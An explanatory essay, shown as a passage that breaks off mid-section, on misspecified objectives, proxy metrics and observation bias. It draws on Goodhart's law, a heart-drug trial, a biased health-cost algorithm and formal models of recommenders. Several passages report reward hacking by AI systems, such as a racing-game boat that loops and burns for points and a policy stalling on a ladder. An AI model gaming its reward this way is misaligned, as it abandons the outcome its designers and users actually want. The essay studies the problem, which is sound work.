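# Misspecified objectives and observation bias: what happens when a planner steers by the wrong features of its world

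## From what is wanted to what is optimised

A planner is any person, organisation or program that chooses actions by comparing their predicted results with an objective. A health ministry that moves money between hospitals to shorten waiting lists is a planner, and so is the software that picks the next video on a phone. Planners can seldom measure what people want from them, so they try to improve a number they can measure, called a metric or proxy.

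The true objective is what the people setting the task want, whether or not anyone can write it down. An objective is misspecified if it ranks some outcomes differently from the true objective. Observation bias is a systematic difference between what someone sees or records and what is there. Misspecification and observation bias can each lead even a competent planner to a bad plan.

Several fields have their own names for this problem. Economists speak of principal–agent problems, in which one party delegates a task to another whose incentives or understanding differ from its own. Machine learning researchers usually discuss it in terms of specification, which Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, use to mean conveying to a system what its designers want from it. In their example, designers want a robot to move a mug to a new place within a certain time, without breaking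 anything. The designers might write a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises slowness and wrong placement. This looks close to what they want, but the formula has no term for a broken mug.

### The chain from wish to plan

Somebody wants an outcome and chooses features of the world to stand for it. A feature is any single aspect of the world that someone can measure or at least describe, such as the minutes a viewer spends watching. The person then keeps records of these features, a formula turns the records into one number, and the planner searches for the plan that makes the number largest.

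Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, use a content recommender as an example, which they constructed to illustrate a theorem and not to describe any company's system. Their designer wants four things: advertising revenue, engagement of good quality, diverse content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, because watch time and clicks stand in for it. Quality and diversity take money and effort to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard. So the designer puts revenue and engagement quality into the metric and leaves the other two out. Diversity and well-being are then unmentioned features, meaning that they matter to the true objective but do not enter the number. (In the model, the total value to the designer rises at first and later falls as the system goes on optimising.)

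In a video service that works this way, the software has only a log, not a direct measure of engagement. The log shows that a video started at 9:04 and ran for forty minutes, but not whether anyone was watching. A formula turns the log into a score, such as minutes watched plus a bonus for each comment. Someone has to choose the size of the bonus, because the log doesn't determine it. The software then searches for a high score by predicting how every candidate video would score for each viewer and playing the one with the highest prediction. When engineers retrain the software on new logs, the search goes further. A planner's optimisation pressure is how widely and how hard it searches for a high score.

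Suppose the formula counts only minutes watched. The service can offer a viewer with a leaking tap an eight-minute repair video, after which she closes the app and mends the tap, or a run of clips that keeps her watching for forty minutes and leaves the tap leaking. The clips score 40 and the video scores 8, so the software, working as designed, shows her the clips. Rudner and Toner thought something like this had already happened on a large scale, because Facebook and YouTube optimised for engagement, and disinformation and extremist material appeared to be highly engaging for some users. They hedged this claim with "it appears", and it is about how the platforms behaved, not how much harm resulted.

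### States, rewards and policies

Computer scientists use a few standard terms to describe a machine planner's task. The state is the full condition of the world at a moment, whether or not anyone observes it. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each situation. A reward function is the formula, or learned model, that scores states, actions or outputs. Van Roy (2025) explains in *Reward Learning* that the reward is easy to define in chess. The state is the position on the board, and the reward can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. The queen needs no separate reward because she matters only so far as she helps the player win.

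Outside board games, the machine receives a stream of observations rather than the state itself, and it must build a working summary from them. Van Roy writes the update as S(t+1) = g(S(t), A(t), O(t+1)), so the new summary depends on the old one, the action just taken and the observation that followed. The person judging the machine may have a quite different summary in mind. A planner or judge who sees only part of the state is working under partial observability.

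Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial. The program acts, the world (or a simulation of it) moves to a new state, and the reward function returns a number. Over many rounds, a training procedure adjusts the policy so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. Reward is summed or averaged over time, so a good policy may lose a little reward now to gain more later. The program learns what is desirable only through the reward. If a boat in a racing game earns points for something other than finishing, the policy that collects the most points may not finish the race. Rudner and Toner recount a case in which the boat looped endlessly in a harbour and repeatedly set itself on fire. This is called reward hacking, in which a machine planner gains a higher score in a way that does not serve the true objective.

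Nobody can easily write a formula for a good summary or a convincing backflip. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, instead learns the reward function from people's choices. A person sees two stretches of behaviour, or two answers from a language model to the same question, and picks the better one. In the common version that Van Roy sets out, the probability that a person prefers one stretch to another is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first stretch's total reward minus the second's. Equal totals give 50 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 per cent. Engineers fit the reward function by adjusting it to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a policy to score well on the fitted function. According to Rudner and Toner, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip this way from hundreds of comparisons between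 pairs of video clips.

RLHF follows the same chain, with the comparisons as the records and the fitted model as the formula. The choice of features is now implicit, since nobody lists them and the model picks up whatever in the clips predicts people's choices. Van Roy recounts a 2017 experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the trained policy reached the top of the ladder and stalled there. Van Roy's explanation is that people choose partly by what they expect to come next, so they prefer a clip that ends near the key to one that ends far from it, even if neither has earned anything yet. Those choices were sensible, but the fitting procedure wrongly treated them as judgments of only the reward within each clip, which made the top of the ladder valuable in itself.

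### Wrong features and faulty records

The viewer with the leaking tap lost out because the metric measured the wrong feature, though she may have watched for all forty minutes. Suppose instead that she fell asleep after ten minutes and the player kept running. The log would then record forty minutes of attention when there were only ten, so even a designer who cared only about attention would have the wrong figure.

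Some notation helps separate these two errors. Let s be the state, x(s) the features chosen to represent the outcome, and d the records of those features. Let U be the true objective and M the metric's formula. People want actions that lead to a high U(s), but the planner picks actions that lead to a high M(d). The metric uses the wrong features if M(x(s)) and U(s) rank states differently even with perfect records. The records are biased if d differs systematically from x(s).

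The two errors can look alike from outside, because in both the number goes up and people are disappointed, but they need different repairs. A camera that detected sleeping viewers would bring d closer to x(s), and the service would then optimise real attention, still at the expense of the tap. Asking viewers whether the video was useful would improve the choice of features but leave the sleepers in the log. A planner can have both errors at once. Both differ from the case in which the reward function and the records are right but the trained system has learned a different goal that happened to earn the same reward during training.

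### Wiener, Kerr, Goodhart and Campbell

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave this warning before the machines it now mostly concerns existed. He had been watching programs that played draughts by giving numerical weights to features such as mobility and pieces gained or lost. The better programs revised these weights to fit the record of won games, and after 10 to 20 hours of this they could beat the people who had programmed them. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) expected similar machines to be used in war. Since nobody could train them on real nuclear wars, they would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game did not match what a country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

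In his best-known sentence, Wiener urges us to make certain that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He was writing about machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that nobody has the information to intervene before they finish. In one of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may be bankrupt, with a mountain of unsaleable bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A wrong purpose does less damage when someone can notice the problem and stop the machine.

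In his 1975 paper "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", the management scholar Steven Kerr described the same mismatch in organisations. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but reward research. Boettger and Greer (1994) replied in "On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B" that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a reward at odds with the stated hope is sometimes a sensible way to do so. The objection has some force, because we can't call a reward misspecified without knowing the true objective, and the hopes an organisation states publicly may be only part of what it wants.

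Charles Goodhart's contribution came out of the failure of an equation he had helped to estimate as an adviser at the Bank of England. The equation, a demand-for-money function, uses incomes and the interest rate to predict how much money people and firms will hold. It looked stable in 1970, and the Bank used it as one argument for dropping direct controls on bank credit. A new regime followed in 1971, and within a couple of years the equation had broken down for broad money (£M3), which includes interest-bearing deposits. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, attributes much of this to banks competing so hard for deposits under the new regime that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. Critics blamed lax monetary policy. The equation kept working for narrow money (M1). Goodhart noticed that in most developed countries, the equation almost always failed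 worst for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

He made that observation into a remark for a 1975 conference in Sydney, which he later quoted in two versions. In one, any pattern found in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The other drops "tend to", so that the pattern will collapse when a government tries to rely on it for control. In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited empirical observation and no deeper analysis.

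The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in Strathern (1997), *Audit in the British University system*, where the measures included examination results. Her sentence is about a measure, whereas Goodhart's is about a relationship between two quantities, and the British monetary case shows that the difference is real. The equation linking broad money to incomes and interest rates had failed. Yet broad money had surged before inflation surged and slackened before inflation slackened, and nearly all British monetarists came away more convinced that it was the figure to watch. The banks changed their behaviour because the rules had changed and they wanted market share, not because they were gaming a target set for them. Goodhart does also allow for gaming on both sides. Authorities that have set a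 target like to show that it is met, and may look away when those they regulate manipulate the result. Later writers have sorted the effects named after him into four kinds.

The popular wording is closer to a statement by the American psychologist Donald Campbell, who made versions of it from 1969 onwards. Campbell held that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the social process it is supposed to monitor. Corruption and distortion are separate harms. Teachers under pressure might alter the answer sheets, which makes the records false, or they might drop history to drill the tested subjects, which leaves the scores accurate but makes the schooling worse.

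## How a planner chooses a proxy

Planners usually choose a proxy because it is cheap to collect, easy to count, available early and has correlated with the outcome in the past. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* lists familiar examples such as test scores for education, step counts for health, GDP for welfare and citation counts for good research. Neth accepts the practical case for proxies, since people have to make decisions even when what they value is too complicated to measure.

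Delay matters a great deal in medicine, for example. To find out whether a drug prevents sudden death after a heart attack, researchers have to wait for patients to die, and most survive. In the heart trial described below, 3 per cent of the patients on placebo died in about ten months. The investigators planned to randomise 4,400 people at 27 centres, according to Veeva's trial listing, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. By contrast, a portable heart recorder can show within a day or so whether a drug has suppressed a patient's irregular beats.

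A planner's choice of proxy also depends on what is easy to count. American insurers already record every bill they pay, but nobody keeps a comparable record of how ill each patient is. Hospitals and insurers therefore often use past spending as a proxy for medical need. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* describes past spending as a common benchmark.

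Past correlation is weak evidence that raising a proxy will raise the outcome, though it seems a better reason for choosing the proxy than convenience. The records usually come from a time when nobody was trying to raise the proxy, or at least not by the means the planner is about to use. For example, people who walk a lot tend to be healthier, partly because walking is good for them and partly because ill people stay at home. If an insurer pays its customers by the step, they may walk more, but some will fake steps, for instance by attaching their pedometers to dogs. The insurer can't work out from the old correlation how many of the new steps will be real and how many fake.

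### Baker's model of a distorted metric

Economists have a small model of this problem. Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) characterises a performance measure by two parameters, its distortion and its risk. Gibbons's *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (2001) gives a two-activity version that is easy to work by hand.

Take a woman who answers the phone at a call centre. She can put extra effort into speed (a₁) and into care over each caller's problem (a₂). Zero stands for how she would work without a bonus, so a negative a₂ means that she takes less care than usual. Her value to the employer, U, and the metric, M, are

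U = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + ε

M = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + φ

where ε and φ are luck. The numbers f₁ and f₂ give the worth of each activity to the employer, and g₁ and g₂ give its effect on the metric. The employer can't write a contract on U, so he pays a salary plus a bonus of b for each unit of M. Effort costs her ½a₁² + ½a₂². She adds speed until the next unit costs her as much as it earns her, which happens at a₁ = b·g₁, and by the same reasoning a₂ = b·g₂. Her effort follows g, and f has no influence on it at all.

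Putting these efforts into the formula for U gives a gain in value of b(f₁g₁ + f₂g₂). This equals b × |f| × |g| × cos θ, where |f| and |g| are the lengths of the arrows f and g, and θ is the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and negative when the angle is larger. Suppose the employer values speed and care equally, so f = (1, 1), and the bonus rate b is 1.

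| Metric | g | Cosine | Effort (speed, care) | Change in metric | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls picked up promptly | (1, 0) | 0.71 | (1, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| Calls finished per hour | (1, −1) | 0 | (1, −1) | +2 | 0 |
| Calls finished per hour, where care is very slow | (1, −2) | −0.32 | (1, −2) | +5 | −1 |

If the employer could pay for value directly, the worker would supply one unit of each activity, worth 2 to him at a cost to her of 1. If he pays for prompt pick-up instead, he gets a value of 1 at a cost to her of ½, so the surplus is half as large. (Gibbons's formulas imply that the best possible bonus on a metric secures a share cos²θ of the full surplus.) When g = (1, −1), no bonus helps the employer. The worker hurries callers off the line and the metric rises by 2, but he is no better off. In the last row, value falls while the metric rises by more than in either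 of the other rows. Neth calls this proxy failure, which means that raising the metric lowers the true objective.

The correlation between M and U may not reveal any of this. Her effort doesn't vary before the employer introduces a bonus, so all the month-to-month variation in the two quantities is luck. Suppose much of that luck is shared, because calls are short and callers are happy in months when the company's products work well. Give the shared part a variance of 9, and add separate noise with a variance of 1 to each quantity. The correlation between metric and value is then 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9 for every metric in the table, including the one that does harm, because g has no effect on the correlation while effort is constant. A perfectly aligned metric, with g = f, would show no correlation with value in such records if its noise were independent of the noise in U.

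Gibbons gives the example of accounting earnings and the stock price. Both rise and fall with the business cycle, so they may correlate well, but earnings reflect only short-run actions, so a manager paid on earnings has a reason to neglect the long run. He concludes that "alignment is more important than noise". This conclusion depends on his assumption that the worker doesn't mind risk. An employer has to compensate a risk-averse worker for pay that varies with luck, which is why Baker keeps risk as a second parameter.

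Some metrics do track what the planner wants. Gibbons cites a firm that installs car windscreens, where output rose after the firm moved its workers from salaries to piece rates. He contrasts this with the car-repair shops of the retailer Sears, which paid mechanics according to the profits on repairs that customers authorised. The mechanics misled customers into authorising repairs they didn't need, and Sears abolished the scheme in 1992. Windscreen installation is a narrow job that a manager can easily monitor. Repair-shop customers have trouble telling whether their cars need the work, so the mechanics could easily raise the metric by deceiving them.

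### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

To learn the direction of g relative to f, somebody has to change the metric and watch the outcome. Cardiologists did this in the late 1980s with a proxy many of them trusted. After a heart attack, some people have frequent extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and they have a higher risk of sudden death. Several drugs suppress the extra beats, but nobody knew whether suppressing them saved lives.

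The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) describes a test that was unusually favourable to the proxy, because it included only patients in whom a drug had already improved the metric. The investigators recruited heart-attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Each patient first tried up to three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) while a recorder counted the extra beats. By the end of March 1989, a drug had suppressed the arrhythmia in 1,727 of 2,309 patients. Only these patients went on to the main trial, which randomly assigned them to the active drug or a placebo.

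Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7 per cent), compared with 22 of the 725 on matching placebos (3.0 per cent). The relative risk was 2.5 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Arrhythmia deaths and non-fatal cardiac arrests, which the drugs were meant to prevent, numbered 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. After one year, 90 per cent of the patients on active drugs were alive, compared with 95 per cent on placebo, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010).

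Without a comparison group, a doctor treating these patients would have had trouble noticing one extra death for every twenty patients in a year. Fainting, non-fatal heart failure and the need for a pacemaker were about equally common in both groups. The recordings looked better, and the patients who came back for appointments were no worse off than expected.

The investigators kept moricizine in the trial for longer. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains that they changed the protocol to try to enrol patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias. They stopped the moricizine part early too, in August 1991, because of excess deaths. The final analysis of encainide and flecainide did not identify the mechanism behind the excess deaths with those drugs, which included deaths from shock after a further heart attack as well as deaths from arrhythmia. The 1989 report left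 open whether the result would apply to other kinds of patients who might receive the drugs.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

In the heart trial, the planner's action broke the link between proxy and outcome. A proxy can also fail because that link was never the same for everyone. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examines a commercial program that American health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. The program uses a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict how much each patient will cost in the following year, and hospitals treat this prediction as a measure of need.

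The data came from one large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues found that, at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

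The program nevertheless did its assigned task well, predicting costs about right for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs a year. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that come with poverty, such as transport and childcare, and to discrimination and mistrust in dealings with doctors, but they don't estimate how much each contributes to the gap. The program's manufacturer had chosen the wrong feature to predict, though the bills themselves were sound records, unlike crime figures that depend on where the police patrol.

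To measure how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a fairer ranking. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. Black patients' share of those above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The researchers then trained three new models in the same way on two-thirds of the data, each with a different target, and tested them on the remaining third. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the top-risk group under the total-cost model and 26.7 per cent under the chronic-conditions model. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at identifying costly patients. Those it flagged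 accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, compared with 16.5 per cent for those flagged by the total-cost model. The researchers also worked with the manufacturer to test a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. In a national dataset, this target reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent.

These results show who would be selected, but not how much the newly selected patients' health would improve. Both the old target and the new ones rest on the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme. A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because patients who seldom see a doctor are less likely to be diagnosed. If Black patients see doctors less often at a given level of illness, the count understates their need and may understate the gap. The blood tests help somewhat, though they also require a visit.

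The candidate targets were all highly correlated with one another, and a developer could have defended any of them. Cost had the practical advantages described earlier, and the Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used programs of this kind by how well they predicted cost. A developer who followed the industry's standard of accuracy would have had no warning that cost was a poor proxy.

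### Prentice's criteria and the surrogate paradox

Medical researchers use the term "surrogate endpoint" for a measurement that stands in for the true outcome. In "Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials" (1989), the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate is valid if a test of whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome.

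Statisticians usually turn his paper into four checks. Write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome:

1. Z affects S.
2. Z affects T.
3. S and T are associated.
4. Once S is known, Z adds no further information about T, or P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

The most important criterion is the fourth, which requires the treatment's whole effect on the outcome to show up in the surrogate. If it had held in the heart trial, and patients with fewer extra beats had been less likely to die, then reducing extra beats across the treated group would have lowered the death rate. The death rate rose, so the drugs must have affected survival in some way that the count of extra beats didn't reflect.

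The criterion is hard to check. Researchers need a trial that measures T, which they hoped to avoid measuring, and a trial that finds no remaining effect of Z may have been too small to detect one. A surrogate that meets the criterion for one drug can fail for the next, which may act on the body by another route. Because the treatment affects S, comparing patients with equal S can mislead when a hidden factor, such as general frailty, influences both S and T.

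Chen, Geng and Jia named the surrogate paradox in "Criteria for surrogate end points" (2007). In this paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele later distinguished three ways this can happen. The treatment may affect the outcome directly, a hidden factor may produce the association between surrogate and outcome, or the treatment may improve the surrogate mainly in people for whom the surrogate has little effect on the outcome.

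An invented example shows how that last route works. Suppose a drug given to 100 patients moves a blood marker from bad to good in 60 of them and from good to bad in the other 40. A good marker adds 10 percentage points to the chance of survival for each of the 60, and 50 points for each of the 40. So a good marker helps every patient, and the drug raises the number of patients who have one by 20. But the drug saves 6 people in the larger group (60 × 0.1) and kills 20 in the smaller (40 × 0.5), so it kills 14 more patients than it saves.

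For these reasons, many statisticians now look across completed trials, instead of within one, to see whether treatments that improved the surrogate more also improved the outcome more. In each trial, somebody intervened to change the proxy, so this comparison is much closer to what a planner needs than a correlation across patients. The evidence is often missing. Joshua Wallach and colleagues (2024) looked at 37 surrogate markers that the US Food and Drug Administration lists for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, they found no eligible meta-analysis of trials that tested the link between the marker and a clinical outcome.

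### Choosing a metric from past experiments

Online services have far more experiments to draw on. In an A/B test, a company shows a new version of its site to a random share of its users and compares them with the rest. The company usually cares about an outcome that takes a long time to observe, such as whether people are still customers in a year, but it has to decide in a couple of weeks.

Picking a quick metric by intuition can go badly wrong. Ron Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft described in 2012 how a bug in the Bing search engine gave users very poor results during an experiment. The bug would have counted as an improvement on either of two metrics, because queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent as people had to search again, and revenue per user rose by more than 30 per cent as the advertisements became relatively more attractive.

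Companies can instead use past experiments to choose the metric. For every old A/B test, analysts write down the effect on each short-term metric and on the long-term one, then look for the combination of short-term effects that best predicts the long-term effect. A related method, which Susan Athey and colleagues proposed in "The Surrogate Index" (2019), uses records of individuals to predict the long-term outcome from several short-term ones, then measures a treatment's effect on the prediction. This gives the right answer if the short-term outcomes together satisfy Prentice's fourth criterion and the relationship between short-term and long-term outcomes is the same in the old records as in the new experiment. In a job-training experiment in California, employment over the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years.

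Netflix has published one of the larger checks. Vickie Zhang and colleagues (2023) took 1,098 test arms from 200 A/B tests and compared the results of a surrogate index built from 14 days of data with the effect measured directly at day 63. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95 per cent of the time. But the index identified only 65 to 79 per cent of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the 63-day results. The high overall agreement is probably partly due to the many tests in which neither method finds an effect. Prediction was also easier in this study than it would be from clicks to, say, a customer's satisfaction over several years, because the long-term outcome was only nine weeks away and the index used early readings of the same outcome.

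Shared noise can also mislead a planner who is choosing a proxy. If chance puts a few extra keen users in the group that sees a new version, the version appears to improve both clicks and retention even if it has no effect. Suppose the true effects of past changes on clicks and on retention are unrelated, each with a variance of 1, and the measurement error in each has a variance of 4. If the errors correlate at 0.8, the measured effects correlate at 3.2/5, or 0.64. An analyst could easily mistake that for good evidence that raising clicks raises retention. In "Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments" (2023), Nilesh Tripuraneni and colleagues at Google first estimate and remove this noise, then choose weights for the short-term metrics much as an investor chooses a portfolio. The best weights depend on the size of the new experiment, because a small one needs less noisy metrics.

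Past experiments cover only the kinds of change that people have tried. If a metric has proved reliable across hundreds of small changes to page layout, the company still has little evidence that it will be reliable for a new recommender, which can raise the same number in ways no layout could.

### Surrogation and the McNamara fallacy

So far the planner has known that its proxy is a proxy, but people often forget this. "Lost in Translation" (Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler, 2012) calls this tendency surrogation. For example, a manager who is supposed to improve customer satisfaction starts to act as if the survey score were customer satisfaction. In the paper's experiments, people treated the measure as the strategy even when the choice that maximised it worked against the strategy.

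Pay strengthened the tendency, but the tendency was more than a rational response to pay, because it persisted when the experimenters removed the incentive and even when maximising the measure cost participants money. Paying people on several measures of the same strategy reduced the additional effect of incentives. In later work, Choi, Hecht and Tayler found less surrogation among managers who had helped to select the strategy, but just taking part in the discussion didn't seem to have the same benefit. Paul Black and colleagues (2021) found surrogation even when managers received a measure with no pay attached.

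Choi, Hecht and Tayler suggest that people swap a hard question for an easier one without noticing, as when they think about the survey score on their screen instead of satisfaction, which is harder to picture. Jeremiah Bentley (2019) found evidence for another route, in which people first distort their decisions to improve a measure they are paid on and then come to believe that the measure drives the outcome, perhaps to feel consistent. Letting them explain their decisions in words reduced both the distortion and the change in belief. These are mostly experiments with simple tasks, so they are better evidence that surrogation exists than of how much harm it does in a company. In a field study of 27 managers, Jeff Reinking and colleagues found that some senior managers want surrogation, and design dashboards so that the people below them will treat the measures as the strategy. This may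 work well when the measures are good, since a junior manager then needs to watch only the dashboard, but it leaves fewer people to notice if the measures stop being good.

The McNamara fallacy is the related mistake of dismissing whatever the metric leaves out. Daniel Yankelovich, who studied public opinion, named it in a 1971 speech after Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968. Yankelovich described four steps. A planner measures whatever is easy to measure, ignores the rest or gives it an arbitrary number, presumes that the rest isn't important, and finally treats it as if it didn't exist.

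Yankelovich was thinking of the Vietnam War, particularly the use of enemy body counts to measure success. The counts were unreliable, and even accurate ones would have revealed little about a guerrilla war in which much depended on villagers' loyalty. In early 1962, Brigadier General Edward Lansdale reportedly told McNamara that his list of metrics lacked an "x-factor". McNamara pencilled it in and asked what it was. When Lansdale replied that it was the feelings of the rural Vietnamese, McNamara erased it and said sarcastically that he couldn't measure it. Two years later Desmond FitzGerald, a senior CIA officer who had been briefing McNamara every week, told him that most of the statistics were meaningless and that the war would be much harder than they had thought. According to the journalist David Halberstam, McNamara nodded and never asked FitzGerald to brief him again.

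## What happens to features the metric leaves out

McNamara erased the feelings of rural Vietnamese from his list of metrics. Leaving something off a list harms it indirectly, when a planner can get a better score by giving up some of it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built a mathematical model to find out when this happens and how bad it can get. Their example is a content recommender with four goals.

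### A limited budget and a lower bound

In the model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each feature that people care about. The true objective U(s) rises whenever one feature rises and the others stay the same. A cost function c(s) measures the resources a state uses, and it also rises with every feature. Because resources are limited, the planner can reach only states with c(s) ≤ 0. Each feature i also has a lower bound bᵢ. For example, content diversity can't get any lower once every viewer sees the same clip.

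The metric M depends on only J of the L features, where J < L, and it rises with each of those J. The planner starts from an initial state and changes the world continuously, always staying within the budget, until M is as high as it can go. All the functions are continuous, so a small change in the state makes only a small change in its value and cost. The model has no measurement error, so if something goes wrong, the cause is the omission of the other features.

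By Theorem 1, if this process settles at some state, every unmentioned feature is at its lower bound there. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a recommender whose metric ignores diversity has settled at the state with the highest possible score, and that some diversity is left. Removing a little diversity doesn't change the score, but it frees some of the budget. Using that to increase watch time, which the metric does count, raises the score without exceeding the budget, so the earlier state didn't have the highest possible score. The same argument applies to any unmentioned feature above its lower bound.

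The planner needs no dislike of diversity for this to happen. Diversity costs something, and the planner can gain by spending it elsewhere.

The proof doesn't use U, so the theorem can't show that the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the result "may not even be suboptimal". For example, a town is probably right to stop maintaining a telephone box that hardly anyone uses, even though this drives a feature to its lower bound.

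### The recommender in numbers

In this example, U = A + B + C + D and the metric is A + B, where A is the recommender's advertising revenue, B is engagement quality, C is content diversity and D is community well-being. The constraint A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100 represents the limits on viewers' attention and screen space. Because of the squares, each extra unit of a feature uses up more of the limit than the one before.

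Suppose the lower bounds are zero and the service starts at (4, 4, 5, 5). Diversity and well-being start fairly high because viewers see videos in random or chronological order. The squares add up to 82, so some of the budget is unused. Suppose also that the system uses this spare budget first, and keeps A equal to B and C equal to D throughout.

| A and B (each) | C and D (each) | Metric A + B | True objective U |
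|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 6.68 | 2.32 | 13.4 | 18 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, revenue and quality rise without any loss of diversity or well-being, and U reaches 20, the most that the budget allows. After that, the system can raise its score only by reducing diversity and well-being, and each unit of gain requires a larger loss than the last. At (5, 5, 5, 5), a small gain in revenue reduces diversity by about the same amount, but at (7, 7, 1, 1) it reduces diversity by about seven times the gain. The system continues because the lost diversity doesn't affect its score. By the end, the metric has risen by more than three-quarters and the designer is worse off than at the start.

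Measuring more features reduces the damage. If the metric includes J of the four features, equally weighted, U ends at 10√J, which is 10 for one feature, 14.1 for two and 17.3 for three. Even when the metric leaves out only one feature, U ends slightly below its starting value of 18.

### When the loss has no limit

The recommender's losses stop growing once diversity and well-being reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the condition under which losses could be arbitrarily large, if the features the metric leaves out could fall far enough.

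It needs one definition. For a number u, optimisation is u-costly if pushing the metric towards its highest attainable value, or upwards without limit, guarantees that U ends at u or below. (If the metric only keeps returning towards its highest value, U need only keep returning to u or below, or arbitrarily close to it.) Theorem 2 then states that two conditions are equivalent:

1. For every number u, the set of states with c(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact.
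2. For every number u, every continuous and strictly increasing metric on fewer than L features, and every unmentioned feature k, there is a number β such that optimisation is u-costly whenever the lower bound b_k is below β.

A set of points in ordinary space is compact if it contains its own edge and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. The set here contains its edge because U and c are continuous. So the condition means that going far enough in any direction will either break the budget or bring U below the standard u, however low that standard is. Neth points out that the set in the first condition ignores the lower bounds.

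The proof that compactness leads to loss extends the argument for Theorem 1. It starts with a standard u, such as the value of the world today. Compactness guarantees that one of the feasible states meeting this standard has the highest score on the metric. If an unmentioned feature k can be lowered slightly from that state, the planner can use the freed resources to raise a feature that the metric counts. The new state is feasible and scores higher than any state that meets the standard, so it must fall below the standard. A planner that keeps raising its score will therefore end up below the standard. The same reasoning works for any standard, however low.

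For the converse, suppose that the set extends to infinity for some u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then construct a metric and a route through the states along which the score rises as far as it can go, and U keeps returning to at least u.

Diminishing returns are enough for the condition to hold. A feature's sensitivity is the gain in U from a small increase in the feature, divided by the cost of that increase. The set is compact for every u if three things are true: each sensitivity never rises as its feature grows and eventually shrinks towards zero; U and c are both sums of separate terms, one per feature; and the cost of an extra unit never drops below a fixed positive amount.

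Neth gives an example with constant returns, where the condition fails. The budget is x + y ≤ 5 and U = x + 2y, so a unit of x can always be traded for a unit of y, which is worth twice as much. If the metric is y and the lower bounds are zero, the planner spends the whole budget on y and reaches U = 10, the best possible result, even though the metric ignores x. If the metric were x, U would be 5. An incomplete metric can therefore be harmless when returns are constant, but only if the designer happens to pick the right feature.

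### Neth's two balance conditions

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain proxy failure. To show that it is too weak, he imagines a world with two features, such as happiness (x) and beauty (y). The true objective is U = x + y, the lower bounds are zero, and the budget is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Compactness holds in this world. The best state within the budget has x and y both at about 3.32, so U is about 6.64.

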